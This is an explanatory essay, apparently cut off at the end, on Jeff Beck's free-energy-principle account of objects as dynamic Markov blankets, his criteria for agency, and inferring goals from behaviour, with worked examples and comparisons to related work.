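# Jeff Beck on agency, goals and the free energy principle

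## Jeff Beck and the boundary that makes something an object

Jeff Beck is a mathematician and computational neuroscientist who works with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes anything with a lasting boundary as if it modelled its surroundings. He uses it to say what an object is, when an object counts as an agent, and what it means for an agent to have goals. His accounts of agents and goals both build on his account of objects, which is mostly a theory of boundaries.

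Beck took his PhD in mathematics at Northwestern University. In the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (2025), he recalls studying pattern formation, particularly in combustion synthesis, the burning of materials that never turn into gas. He later moved to neuroscience to study how brains represent and reason with uncertainty. His papers from early 2025 list two affiliations, Duke University's Department of Neurobiology and Noumenal Labs. The company's investor profile, Capital Factory's *Noumenal Labs*, describes it as a Dallas robotics business with a first contract to clear vegetation on Texas solar farms.

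Beck sets out his theory of objects in a paper with Maxwell Ramstead, a colleague at Noumenal Labs. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) gives the definitions, an algorithm and four simulations. *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025), with Beck as last author, applies similar ideas to the design of AI. Much of the rest comes from conversations with Tim Scarfe, host of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. One of these, from January 2026, appears under several titles. Machine Learning Street Talk published the transcript as *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026) and the podcast episode as *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026), and "The Brain Is Just Specialized Agents Talking To Each Other" and "If You Can't See Inside..." appear to be the same conversation. Beck is less precise in conversation than in print, so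 his remarks there shouldn't be treated as definitions.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle, and its plainest version is a claim about survival. Ramstead and colleagues write that anything that persists in an environment must come to represent or model that environment. A cell with no model of the chemistry around it would stop existing. Beck uses the same example in his December 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, but adds that the cell may only behave as if it had a model.

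The term "free energy" comes from statistical physics. The theory defines surprise as the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, so less probable observations are more surprising. Surprise is usually too hard to compute exactly, so the theory uses free energy instead, which is easier to compute and never smaller than the surprise. Free energy equals average energy minus entropy, where energy measures how badly a guess about hidden causes fits the evidence and entropy measures how spread out the guess is. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that the entropy term is the only difference between minimising free energy and minimising plain energy, and that the easiest way to think of it is as regularisation, the standard method for keeping a model from putting too much weight on one answer.

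Beck supports the free energy principle but is critical of how it has been developed. In the December 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he credits Friston with a link between information theory and statistical physics that applies almost everywhere. He also jokes that Friston has written variations on one paper, moving from epidemiology to the social sciences to physics. The result, in Beck's words, has been "a lot of breadth, and not a lot of depth". Most models built on the principle are still small toy worlds, which he blames on an emphasis on evangelism and a preference for exact Bayesian methods that were hard to scale. He doesn't make the harsher criticism that a framework which fits everything rules nothing out. He values the principle as a common language for people in very different fields, and he wants them to start solving hard problems with it.

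### Markov blankets

The free energy principle needs a definition of a boundary, and it borrows one from Judea Pearl's work on graphs of random variables. Call the variables inside a system $z$, those outside it $s$, and those on the boundary $b$. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

$$p(s,z\mid b)=p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b)$$

Once you know what happens at the boundary, knowing about the outside doesn't help you infer anything more about the inside. For example, if you have a full record of the heat passing through the walls of a sealed room, the weather report won't improve your estimate of the air temperature indoors.

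For systems that change over time, Beck and Ramstead write the same idea as three coupled equations, with a separate noise term $\eta$ in each:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=f_s(s,b)+\eta_s$$

$$\frac{db}{dt}=f_b(s,b,z)+\eta_b$$

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f_z(b,z)+\eta_z$$

The first equation doesn't contain the inside variable $z$, and the last doesn't contain the outside variable $s$, so each side can affect the other only by moving the boundary. The two authors reason that someone who knows the boundary's whole path can treat it as a known force that drives two unconnected systems.

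That step holds if someone sets the boundary's path by hand, but it can fail if they only watch the boundary. For example, if $b$ moves at a rate of exactly $s+z$, its path reveals the sum, so anyone who also learns $s$ can work out $z$. The independence returns when the two sides never drive the same boundary variable. The boundary then splits into sensory variables, which the outside moves, and active variables, which the inside moves. The three equations alone therefore don't guarantee a blanket, but the problem is small because Beck and Ramstead use a split into sensory and active variables anyway when they define a policy.

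The independence is also a property of paths. Systems that obey these equations do not in general have a blanket in their steady-state distribution, which describes how often their states occur in the long run. Earlier work on the principle relied heavily on steady states, and some of the later disputes arose from this reliance.

### From boundary to policy to type

Divide the boundary into actions $a$ and observations $o$. The statistics of the boundary's path are then the joint probability of whole histories of both, $p(a_\tau,o_\tau)$, and Bayes' rule extracts from it

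$$p(a^t\mid o_{\tau<t})$$

This is the probability of each action at time $t$ given everything the system has received before. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, call such a rule a policy. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that a policy is just an input-output relationship, so even a rock has one, and he looks for something else that makes agents special.

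The formula does not contain $z$. Two systems whose boundaries have the same path statistics affect their surroundings in the same way, whatever happens inside them, so Beck and Ramstead count them as the same object type. A thermostat with a bimetal strip and a thermostat with a chip would be the same type if they switched the heating at the same temperatures with the same delays. Beck and Ramstead call this strong equivalence. Weak equivalence requires only the same long-run boundary statistics, which they connect to how much reward an agent collects.

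Defining types this way makes them relative to an environment, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge. The three equations look the same from either side of the boundary, so the boundary's statistics also contain the environment's "policy", the probability of each observation given past actions. If the thermostat is moved from a flat to a greenhouse, its boundary statistics may change even though the device itself hasn't. This will seem odd to anyone who thinks of a type as intrinsic to an object.

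The boundary also gives them a route back to free energy. They start from a principle of the physicist Edwin Jaynes called maximum caliber: of all the probability distributions over histories that satisfy some known constraint, choose the one that departs least from the physics you already assumed. If $p$ is the assumed physics and the constraint fixes the average of some quantity $f$, the answer is

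$$q=\frac{1}{Z}\,p\,\exp\!\left(-\int \lambda(t)\cdot f\,dt\right)$$

where $\lambda$ measures how hard the constraint has to push at each moment and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The free energy is $-\log Z$. When the constraint applies to a boundary, Beck and Ramstead call this free energy an "ontological potential function", because it determines how matter and energy must behave for an object of that type to exist.

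A flame burning along a one-dimensional fuse is a simple example. The boundary is the point between burned and unburned fuse, and the only constraint is that the temperature there equals the ignition temperature. The most probable temperature profile then obeys the ordinary heat equation with cooling, plus a point source of heat at the boundary with strength proportional to $\lambda$. The constraint is enough to recover this source, which represents the heat a flame must release to keep burning.

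### Too many blankets

In the flame example, the physicist chose the boundary. Having a Markov blanket isn't enough to define an object without that choice, because almost everything has one. On a line of elements that each interact only with their nearest neighbours, a single element at a single instant has a blanket of eight: three elements at the previous time step, three at the next and one on each side. The number of possible blankets grows very quickly with the size of the system. Beck and Ramstead note that finding them is NP-hard, which in practice means that brute force won't work for large systems, even when the blankets don't move.

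Much of the earlier literature also required a blanket to keep the same elements over time. Beck and Ramstead think this requirement wrongly excludes flames and travelling waves, which pass through matter and never consist of the same bits for long. They think it also wrongly admits any arbitrary stretch of unlit fuse.

They instead apply Occam's razor to the system as a whole, keeping the partition that gives the simplest description of everything, both inside and outside the boundary. Beck explains the idea to Machine Learning Street Talk as drawing a circle around some microscopic elements. The circle is a good one if it summarises the system's behaviour so well that you can stop tracking the elements. Pressure, volume and temperature pass this test for a gas because a short equation describes how they change.

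The paper's example is the proton. A proton contains many smaller particles, but someone who knows that the label "proton" applies can predict how it will respond to its surroundings without thinking about those particles. Beck and Ramstead say that their labels need have no metaphysical significance. They also note that this changes the role of surprise. The usual slogan in the free energy literature is that things minimise surprise, which is true more or less by definition. Their version is that calling something an object of a certain type minimises the observer's surprise, a claim that can turn out to be false. This seems the better slogan, but it makes objecthood depend partly on what the observer measures and which models the observer is willing to consider.

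### How the detection algorithm works

Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm, dynamic Markov blanket detection, to find such partitions in data. It models recordings of many small elements, such as the positions of balls or the temperatures along a fuse, as all driven by a few large-scale variables for outside, boundary and inside. The data contain neither these variables nor labels assigning each element to the outside, boundary or inside, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the variables.

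1. For each element at each moment, it computes the probability that the element belongs to the outside, the boundary or the inside, given its current estimate of the large-scale variables.
2. Given those labels, it infers the large-scale variables, with a forward and a backward pass through the whole recording.
3. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle, then updates the rules of the model (how the large-scale variables drive each other, how elements with a given label behave, how often labels change) and starts again.

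Two restrictions ensure that the result is still a blanket. The matrix that governs the large-scale variables has zeros in the entries that would let the inside and outside act on each other directly. An element also can't go from inside to outside without first becoming part of the boundary. Because an element's label can change, an object can move through a medium or exchange matter with it and still be the same object.

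The Bayesian fitting favors simpler models. An extra variable spreads the model's probability over more possibilities, so the algorithm keeps it only if the fit improves enough to compensate. The score that measures this trade-off is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. For every experiment, the authors ran the algorithm at least 10 times, with 50 training epochs (passes through the data) each time, and reported the run with the best score.

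### Newton's cradle and the burning fuse

Newton's cradle is a desk toy with five hanging balls. When a ball swings in at one end, it sends a ball out at the other. Beck and Ramstead simulated it with zero, one, two or three balls pulled aside at the start, and gave all the balls small random nudges. For comparison, they used an older static method to look for a blanket in the forces between balls. It found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging.

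The dynamic algorithm produced two main ways of labeling the balls. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object, whichever side they are on, and the nearly stationary balls are the environment. The boundary consists of balls that briefly pick up speed in a collision, so most of the time no ball is labeled as boundary. In the other, the stationary balls are the boundary, and the balls swinging on the two sides are the object and the environment. Balls that move together always get the same label.

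Beck and Ramstead say people naturally see the toy in these two ways, as a single pendulum or as two groups that strike each other in turn. That sounds right, but it is their observation about perception, and they didn't test it on viewers. The experiment does show that a partition can follow the motion, whereas the static method returned the same ball regardless. It also produced two reasonable answers to the question of what the object is, which is a difficulty for the view that there is only one correct way to divide the world into objects.

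The burning fuse simulation draws on work that Beck published with V. A. Volpert in 2003 on waves in a simple model of solid flames. It models a line of fuel particles, an oxidiser that diffuses in from the side, and ignition at a critical temperature. The algorithm received fuel, oxidiser and temperature observations from 200 flame histories, each sampled at 200 locations and 800 points in time. Some flames burned steadily, while others pulsed or went out.

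In the best-scoring solutions, the burning zone is the object, with one boundary in front of it and another behind. The burned and unburned parts of the fuse together make up the environment, although they behave very differently. The labels move with the flame, and in one example where the flame goes out at about time 120, the object disappears too. The algorithm sometimes found less sensible partitions, such as one with the burned stretch as the object, but these scored worse, so the simplicity rule worked as intended in this case.

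Beck and Ramstead were surprised to find that the outside variable tracks the flame's position, while the inside variable tracks the heat released and shows little correlation with position. A likely reason is that the position of the front is a fact about the environment, namely how much of the fuse has already burned. They take the result as support for giving the environment a larger part in models of this kind. It is also a reason not to assume that the inside variable is where an object's information about itself is held.

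Two further tests were less thorough. On the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system whose state circles one of two centres and occasionally switches to the other, the algorithm labelled one centre as object, the other as environment and the crossings as boundary. In a simulated cell made of particles that attract and repel each other, it could identify up to 11 objects and used five, including a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus.

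### The dispute over blankets

The algorithm is partly an answer to critics who think the free energy literature relies too heavily on Markov blankets. Beck and Ramstead summarise several of them. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues object that finding a blanket in a real system requires substantial modelling decisions, and that interesting systems have many blankets. Raja and colleagues, in *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021), deny that defining an object by its blanket is as obvious as defenders claim. Aguilera and colleagues (2022) ask how a principle that supposedly covers nearly everything can depend on such special assumptions about blankets and steady states. Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) belongs to a line of criticism that cites organisms and flames, which exchange matter with their surroundings and have no fixed boundary.

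Beck and Ramstead reply that most of this trouble comes from treating blankets as static. On flames they have the better of the argument. The fuse is a working example of a blanket that moves through matter, and one example is enough to refute the claim that there can't be any. To Aguilera and colleagues they concede that the steady-state version of the principle covers only a particular class of objects, those that interact weakly or sparsely with their environment, and they retreat to the version about paths. (They also enjoy pointing out, in a footnote, that Raja and colleagues' own suggested alternative is maximum entropy, a close relative of the principle they start from themselves.)

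The objection from Bruineberg and colleagues holds up better. Beck and Ramstead admit that to pick out interesting objects they had to go beyond the logic of the free energy principle and add a rule about simplicity. The user also still sets the maximum number of objects, the number of dimensions for each large-scale variable and the number of different behaviours an element with a given label may show. These modelling choices are milder than drawing the boundary by hand, but four simulations don't show how much the results depend on them. Beck and Ramstead's claim to have resolved the debate "empirically" is too strong.

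Beck and Ramstead say that no one should rely on the algorithm for prediction, for two reasons. It assumes linear dynamics, so it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise. It also assumes that changes of label are independent of the large-scale variables, so the labels drift towards pure guesswork as soon as the data stop. These limits matter more than technical limits usually would, because Beck and Ramstead judge a label by whether it helps an observer predict. So far they have shown only that the algorithm's partitions compress existing recordings.

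Beck has since tried the approach on Lenia, a computer-simulated world in which small creatures swim, hit obstacles, lose their shape and recover it. He wanted to know whether a swimmer would lose its identity on impact and regain it later, and he told Machine Learning Street Talk that the method "more or less" captures this.

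## What makes an object an agent

Beck and Ramstead's definition of an object covers flames, protons and people, and doesn't distinguish agents from other objects. Beck accepts this. In the January 2026 conversation with Tim Scarfe on Machine Learning Street Talk, he says that a purist about the free energy principle has to treat an agent as a very sophisticated object, one whose internal states represent things over long time scales and whose behavior depends heavily on context.

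1. If an agent is anything that executes a policy, then everything is an agent, even a rock.
2. When people distinguish themselves from amoebas, they mention planning, counterfactual reasoning and goals. All of these concern how a system computes its policy.
3. An outside observer sees only the policy. A system may simulate the consequences of many actions and pick the best, but from outside this looks like any other function.
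4. Science is about prediction and data compression and nothing else, so the observer should keep the simplest model that predicts the behaviour.
5. If the simplest model is one that plans, the observer may as well call the system an agent.

Steps 2 and 5 don't quite match. Step 2 treats planning as something that happens inside the object, and Beck says that anything that demonstrably plans is "definitely an agent". Step 5 is a rule for observers who can't look inside, and it can give the wrong answer. Beck admits that behaviour alone will never settle whether an object is an agent, which is why he says "as if" so often.

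Scarfe compares this to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Beck agrees. As Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), however, Dennett counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it behaves rationally, whether or not it "really" has beliefs. For Beck, whether the system really plans is a further fact that opening it up could reveal.

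Beck dislikes thresholds and treats agency as a matter of degree. To measure it, he would fit a model to the system and see how sophisticated the model's internal states had to be. Scarfe mentions a friend who ranks agents by the type of computation they perform, from finite-state machines up to Turing machines, and Beck says his own measure would look much like that if he had to give one. But a system with more sophisticated internal states doesn't necessarily plan. A machine that stores a million chess openings may need far more internal states than a small program that looks two moves ahead, yet only the small program plans.

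### Rock, amoeba, closed box, recording, upload

A rock is clearly not an agent by Beck's test, because Newton's laws and a few numbers predict what it does, and a planning model would add parts without adding accuracy. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the same point about a falling stone, since anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola. Beck mentions the amoeba only as a contrast to people and doesn't say whether it is an agent. If a short rule such as "crawl towards the stronger chemical signal" predicts its movements well enough, his test doesn't count it as an agent, though it would still be more sophisticated than the rock.

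For the closed box, Beck imagines a program that runs a massive Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and favours those that turn out well, and then carries out the best plan. Beck knows that the program plans because he wrote it. Someone who sees only its outputs doesn't know this, and Beck could describe exactly the same behaviour with a policy function. If a search is shorter to describe than a table of every response, the simplicity test would correctly lead the outsider to conclude that the program plans. It would lead to the same conclusion about a machine that really did contain the table.

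Scarfe then argues by reductio that if we record the path an agent's computation actually took, the recording has surely lost whatever agency the original had. Beck agrees, and says that considering the alternatives is the fundamental feature of an agent. However, the simplicity test can't distinguish the original from the recording using only the recorded episode, where they behave identically. If a chess opponent makes a different move, a planner responds to it, while a recording plays on regardless. The test therefore needs data from varied situations, and preferably an observer who can intervene.

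The last case is a high-fidelity computer simulation of Beck. He first says that it wouldn't be an agent, then that he doesn't know. If someone put the simulation in his body, he would have to call it an agent, because it would be doing exactly the same calculations. He then says that an agent absolutely "needs to be physical". Even if a computer ran a model of an agent that predicted the agent perfectly, he wouldn't call the model an agent.

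Beck asserts this more than he argues for it. The calculations are the same with and without the body, so the body must make the difference, but he doesn't say how. Based on his theory of objects, he could reply that an upload with no connection to the world has no boundary with it, and so has no observations, actions or policy. But this is a reason to require a connection rather than a body, and an upload in a simulated world would have a connection. Beck and Ramstead found all their own objects in simulations. Requiring a body also draws a sharp line, which is odd given Beck's complaint a moment later that philosophers want clear lines where his own field has error bars.

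### The simplicity test in numbers

Beck gives a rough example of the test. Someone models a system as an input-output function and needs a lot of parameters, then models it as a tree search and needs about 40. They keep the tree search and call the system an agent. Beck doesn't say how many parameters the function has, or how to weigh parameters against accuracy, so the numbers that follow are only an illustration. Suppose that the function has 1,000 parameters and that there are 10,000 observations. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for comparing models, charges a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ observations

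$$\frac{k}{2}\ln n$$

The result, in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), is $20\times 9.21\approx 184$ for the planner and $500\times 9.21\approx 4{,}605$ for the function. The function is preferred only if it fits the data better by more than about 4,421 nats. That is 0.44 nats per observation, so the function must give the observed actions about 56% more probability than the planner does, on (geometric) average.

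This is a high bar, but more data lowers it, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of $n$, while an advantage in fit grows with $n$. If the function fits better by 0.1 nats per observation, the planner still scores better at 10,000 observations, but the function scores better after about 52,000. People and animals plan imperfectly, so a flexible function will often fit their behavior better. An observer who watched for long enough might then stop calling something an agent even though it hadn't changed. The natural remedy is a better planning model, with extra parameters for mistakes and habits. The margin in nats measures evidence, so it can't serve as Beck's degree of agency.

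Orseau and colleagues had already built a test of this kind. They compare "devices", which map inputs directly to outputs, with "agents", which choose actions that serve a goal. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{history})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and $M_d$ is the same for devices. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. The table gives the cost of each description in nats, where lower is better.

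| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

These verdicts are sensible, and the 66-step path shows that an object can move clumsily and still count as an agent. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then switches to a different one. Describing this path as a device's takes 64.5 nats. Describing it as an agent's takes 30.3 nats if agents may change goals and 92.1 if they may not. The triangle therefore counts as an agent here only if the observer allows agents to change goals.

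Beck's test has this problem too, because simplicity depends on the language in which the observer writes models. His count of 40 parameters leaves out the search procedure. Orseau and colleagues noticed a similar risk with a scoring rule that takes computing time into account. The rule did not penalize agents for their planning equation, so everything might look like an agent, and they proposed an extra penalty on goals to offset this. A language that can express any program has the opposite problem, because "run this planner" then counts as a description of a device, and it is longer than the agent description by at most a fixed amount, however much data the observer collects.

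Beck could reply that it doesn't matter whether we call the simplest model a function or an agent, only what it does. If the shortest program that predicts a system searches through possible futures, then the simplest model plans. This is a good reply, but it requires a way to recognise planning in an arbitrary program, which Beck hasn't offered.

### Transfer entropy

To measure the degree of agency, Beck suggests something like transfer entropy. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it in 2000 to tell which of two linked processes drives the other. For observations $o$ and actions $a$, its simplest form is

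$$T_{o\to a}=H(a_{t+1}\mid a_t)-H(a_{t+1}\mid a_t,o_t)$$

where $H$ is entropy, here the uncertainty about the next action. The first term is the uncertainty that remains when you know the last action, and the second is what remains when you also know the last observation. The difference is how much the observation helps. Longer histories can replace the single steps, which suits Beck, because he wants to estimate over what period a system takes in information.

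Schreiber applied transfer entropy to the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. More information seemed to pass from heart to breathing than the other way, though he noted that both might be responding to a common trigger. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) treats transfer entropy as a measure of conditional correlation rather than direct effect. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy doesn't strictly measure information flow either.

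Beck concedes that transfer entropy has a more basic limit. It measures how sophisticated a policy is, but doesn't show whether the system has a reward function or plans. For example, a relay that repeats a random coin toss one step later doesn't plan, yet it scores a full bit per step, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A walker that knows the map, plans a route and follows it through an unchanging landscape scores zero once the histories are long enough, because everything it sees on the way follows from its past moves.

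### Looking from the outside

Beck's account of agents is also in tension with his account of objects. An object's type doesn't depend on what is inside its boundary, so a tree search and a lookup table that gives identical responses are the same type. Only the tree search does any planning, so "agent" in Beck's sense isn't an object type. Inspecting the internal variables that the detection algorithm infers doesn't resolve this, because the paper calls such variables "possibly fictive".

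The best reply is that a table with a response to every sequence of 100 yes-or-no inputs would need about $10^{30}$ rows, so any system small enough to exist must work out its responses somehow. Planning is a good way to do that, but not the only one. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. Even without tree search, the network plays at a high level by reacting to the position. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. The network would probably count as an agent under Beck's rule for observers, but not under his requirement of actual planning.

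Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that his detection algorithm needs no changes to handle agents, since one can fit it to an agent and inspect the internal states. The published experiments don't test this, because none of the four simulated systems plans. The published version of the algorithm also assumes linear dynamics. Picking the best of several options isn't a linear operation, so the algorithm couldn't have found a planner's rules. Beck and Ramstead present linearity as a simplification and suggest nonlinear replacements, including neural networks, so this limitation may be temporary. Orseau and colleagues' grid would be a good first test, with some walkers that plan and others that only follow walls.

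### Adapting and anticipating

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead count as agents those systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. They object that Orseau and colleagues' test is based only on what a system actually does, so it might attribute a goal to the rock. They also note that a system with a single yes-or-no decision leaves nothing to compress.

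Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right and slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these odds swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts choosing left passes the test.

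This definition and Beck's classify some systems differently. A chess program with fixed rules plans, so Beck counts it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues don't count it as one on its own, because it would keep planning by the old rules if someone changed how pawns move. A simple learner that repeats whatever worked last time adapts without considering possible futures, so it is an agent under their definition but not under Beck's. Thermostats are hard to classify. Orseau and colleagues think describing a thermostat as an agent is about as easy as describing it as a device. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but that it is one together with its designers, who would have built it differently in that case.

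*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition for AI systems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that a modeller can write essentially the same causal model in two ways and find an agent in only one. Beck's account is therefore not the only one in which agency depends on the modelling language.

Friston's own distinction is closer to Beck's. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) draws a "bright line" between systems that model the consequences of their actions and those that don't. A thermostat is merely reactive. An insect might be "sentient", which here means only that it plans using the sensations it expects its actions to bring. A mammal might be "intentional", meaning it also works backwards from a goal and rules out moves that can't lead there.

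They apply the distinction to an experiment in which nerve cells in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. They conclude from simulations that such cultures may be sentient in this narrow sense but not intentional. This is the kind of "as if" conclusion Beck describes, because it rests on models that reproduce the behaviour.

Friston and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning can explain neither kind of planning, which seems too strong. They acknowledge in their discussion that model-based reinforcement learning simulates possible futures before selecting actions, and Beck would call that planning. They add to his account by distinguishing planners according to what they aim at. A sentient system prefers certain observations, while an intentional one pursues certain states of the world that produce those observations.

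## Goals as prior beliefs, and why values are hard to read from behaviour

Researchers in active inference represent an agent's goals as a preference distribution, a probability distribution over outcomes that gives high probability to the ones the agent wants. An agent that wants to eat has a prior belief that it will eat, and it acts to make that belief come true. Beck didn't invent this approach, and he is mostly interested in using it to infer what an agent wants from what it does.

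### Risk and ambiguity

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, give the agent two distributions over the same outcomes. One is $Q(o\mid\pi)$, the outcomes it predicts if it follows a plan $\pi$. (They call a plan a "policy", but they mean a sequence of actions, whereas Beck means a rule for responding to inputs.) The other is $P(o)$, the outcomes it prefers. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, and lower is better:

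$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\,H\big[P(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of preferred outcomes to the distribution of predicted ones, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations if it knew the hidden state $s$ of the world. A noisy discotheque is ambiguous, because even someone who knows exactly where they are can't predict what they will hear next. For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up the scores.

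Both distributions are called beliefs, so they are easy to confuse. Someone who expects to miss lunch but would rather not has a high $Q$ (prediction) for hunger and a low $P$ (preference). Unlike a preference, a prediction should change when the evidence goes against it. If an agent revised $P$ every time it went hungry, it would end up wanting to be hungry.

Friston and colleagues define the utility of an outcome as $\ln P(o)$, and only differences in utility matter. Versions of the theory differ in whether preferences are over outcomes or hidden states. *Normative active inference* (2025), which applies the method to AI governance, measures risk over outcomes, as the 2017 paper does. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) measures it over hidden states. A driver with preferences over outcomes wants the fuel gauge to read full, while a driver with preferences over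 hidden states wants the tank to be full.

### An example with no ambiguity

Suppose an agent prefers to be fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1. It always knows which state it is in, so the ambiguity is zero and only the risk counts. The table gives the result of each of its three possible actions, in nats, rounded.

| Action | Chance of ending up fed | Expected cost, $-\mathbb{E}_Q\ln P$ | Entropy of the prediction | Risk (cost minus entropy) |
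|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| C | 1 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

An agent that minimises risk chooses A and turns down a guaranteed meal. An agent that maximised expected log preference, which is the same as minimising the value in the cost column, would choose C. The choices differ because risk also depends on entropy. The preference distribution gives hunger a probability of one tenth, so an action that never leads to hunger doesn't match it.

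This seemingly perverse result arises because 0.9 sets both how much better food is than hunger (by $\ln 9$, about 2.2 nats) and how often the agent should eat. With a preference for food above about 0.924, C has the lowest risk. A modeller who wants the agent always to eat has to set the preference close to 1.

This agent's preferences are harder to infer from its behaviour than the table suggests, because its choices also depend on how consistently it takes the best plan. In the 2017 model, the probability of a plan is proportional to $e^{-\gamma G}$, where $\gamma$ controls this consistency. With $\gamma=1$, the agent chooses A 39% of the time, C 37% and B 24%. With $\gamma=10$, it chooses A 64% of the time and C 35%. An observer must know or assume $\gamma$ to recover the preferences from these frequencies.

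### From behaviour back to reward

Beck's method for inferring a reward function from behaviour is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. He told Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2026 that he likes to call it active inference, because the two are so similar. The observer watches what an organism does, estimates its steady-state distribution over actions and outcomes, and computes a reward function from that distribution. Beck adds that the conversion isn't direct and that "there's some math involved".

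In the simplest case, the calculation is short. The observer picks the highest-entropy model that reproduces the observed averages, and in that model an option with reward $r$ has a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. If a pigeon pecks the left of two keys 80% of the time, then the left key's reward is $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$ higher than the right key's. Reward is then the logarithm of a frequency plus a constant, just as utility in active inference is the logarithm of a preferred probability, so the likeness Beck sees is real. The calculation gets longer when an action also changes which options come later.

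Beck and Ramstead give a more formal version, which builds on weak equivalence. Agents whose boundaries have the same steady-state statistics also collect reward at the same rate, because over an infinite horizon the rate is

$$\bar r=\sum_{a,o}\tilde p(a,o)\,r(a,o)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the steady-state distribution of the boundary. This holds if the reward depends only on actions and outcomes. They then state "the converse": agents with the same steady-state statistics have the same reward function, under the assumptions of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They cite other work for this and don't derive it.

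Beck and Ramstead need the claim about reward functions to read goals from behaviour, and that claim depends on its assumptions. It isn't really the converse, which would be that agents with the same reward rate have the same statistics. The converse is false, because someone who earns 10 every day and someone who earns 20 every other day have the same rate but different statistics.

These assumptions are fairly strong. A reward that depends only on actions and outcomes can't depend on their order, so a person who wants dinner before pudding looks the same as one who wants pudding first. The agent has to choose better options more often, following the exponential rule described above. The usual form of the method also assumes that the agent knows what its actions lead to. If it is wrong about that, the observer will mistake its errors for preferences.

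### Belief and value

In his December 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Beck says that belief and value are "fundamentally conflated" when all you observe is action, and that separating them is mathematically impossible.

Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and would pay $10 to avoid getting wet. Another thinks it is 0.8 and would pay only $2.50. Both expect to lose $2 by leaving the umbrella at home, so both take it whenever carrying it costs less than $2. They make the same choices, although they disagree about the chance of rain and how bad it is to get wet.

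The general argument takes one line. If an agent has beliefs $p(s)$ and values $u(a,s)$, then for any other beliefs $p'(s)$ that don't rule out anything $p$ allows,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)=\sum_s p'(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

An agent with beliefs $p'$ and the values in the bracket ranks actions the same way. An observer can therefore assume almost any beliefs and find values that, combined with them, explain the agent's behaviour.

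It may seem that new information would let us tell the two people apart. Suppose carrying the umbrella means a loss of 3, so both leave it at home. Then they hear a forecast that is four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. The first person's estimate of the chance of rain rises to 0.5 and their expected loss without the umbrella rises to 5, so they take it. The second person's estimate rises to 0.94, but their expected loss is 2.35, which is still less than 3, so they leave it.

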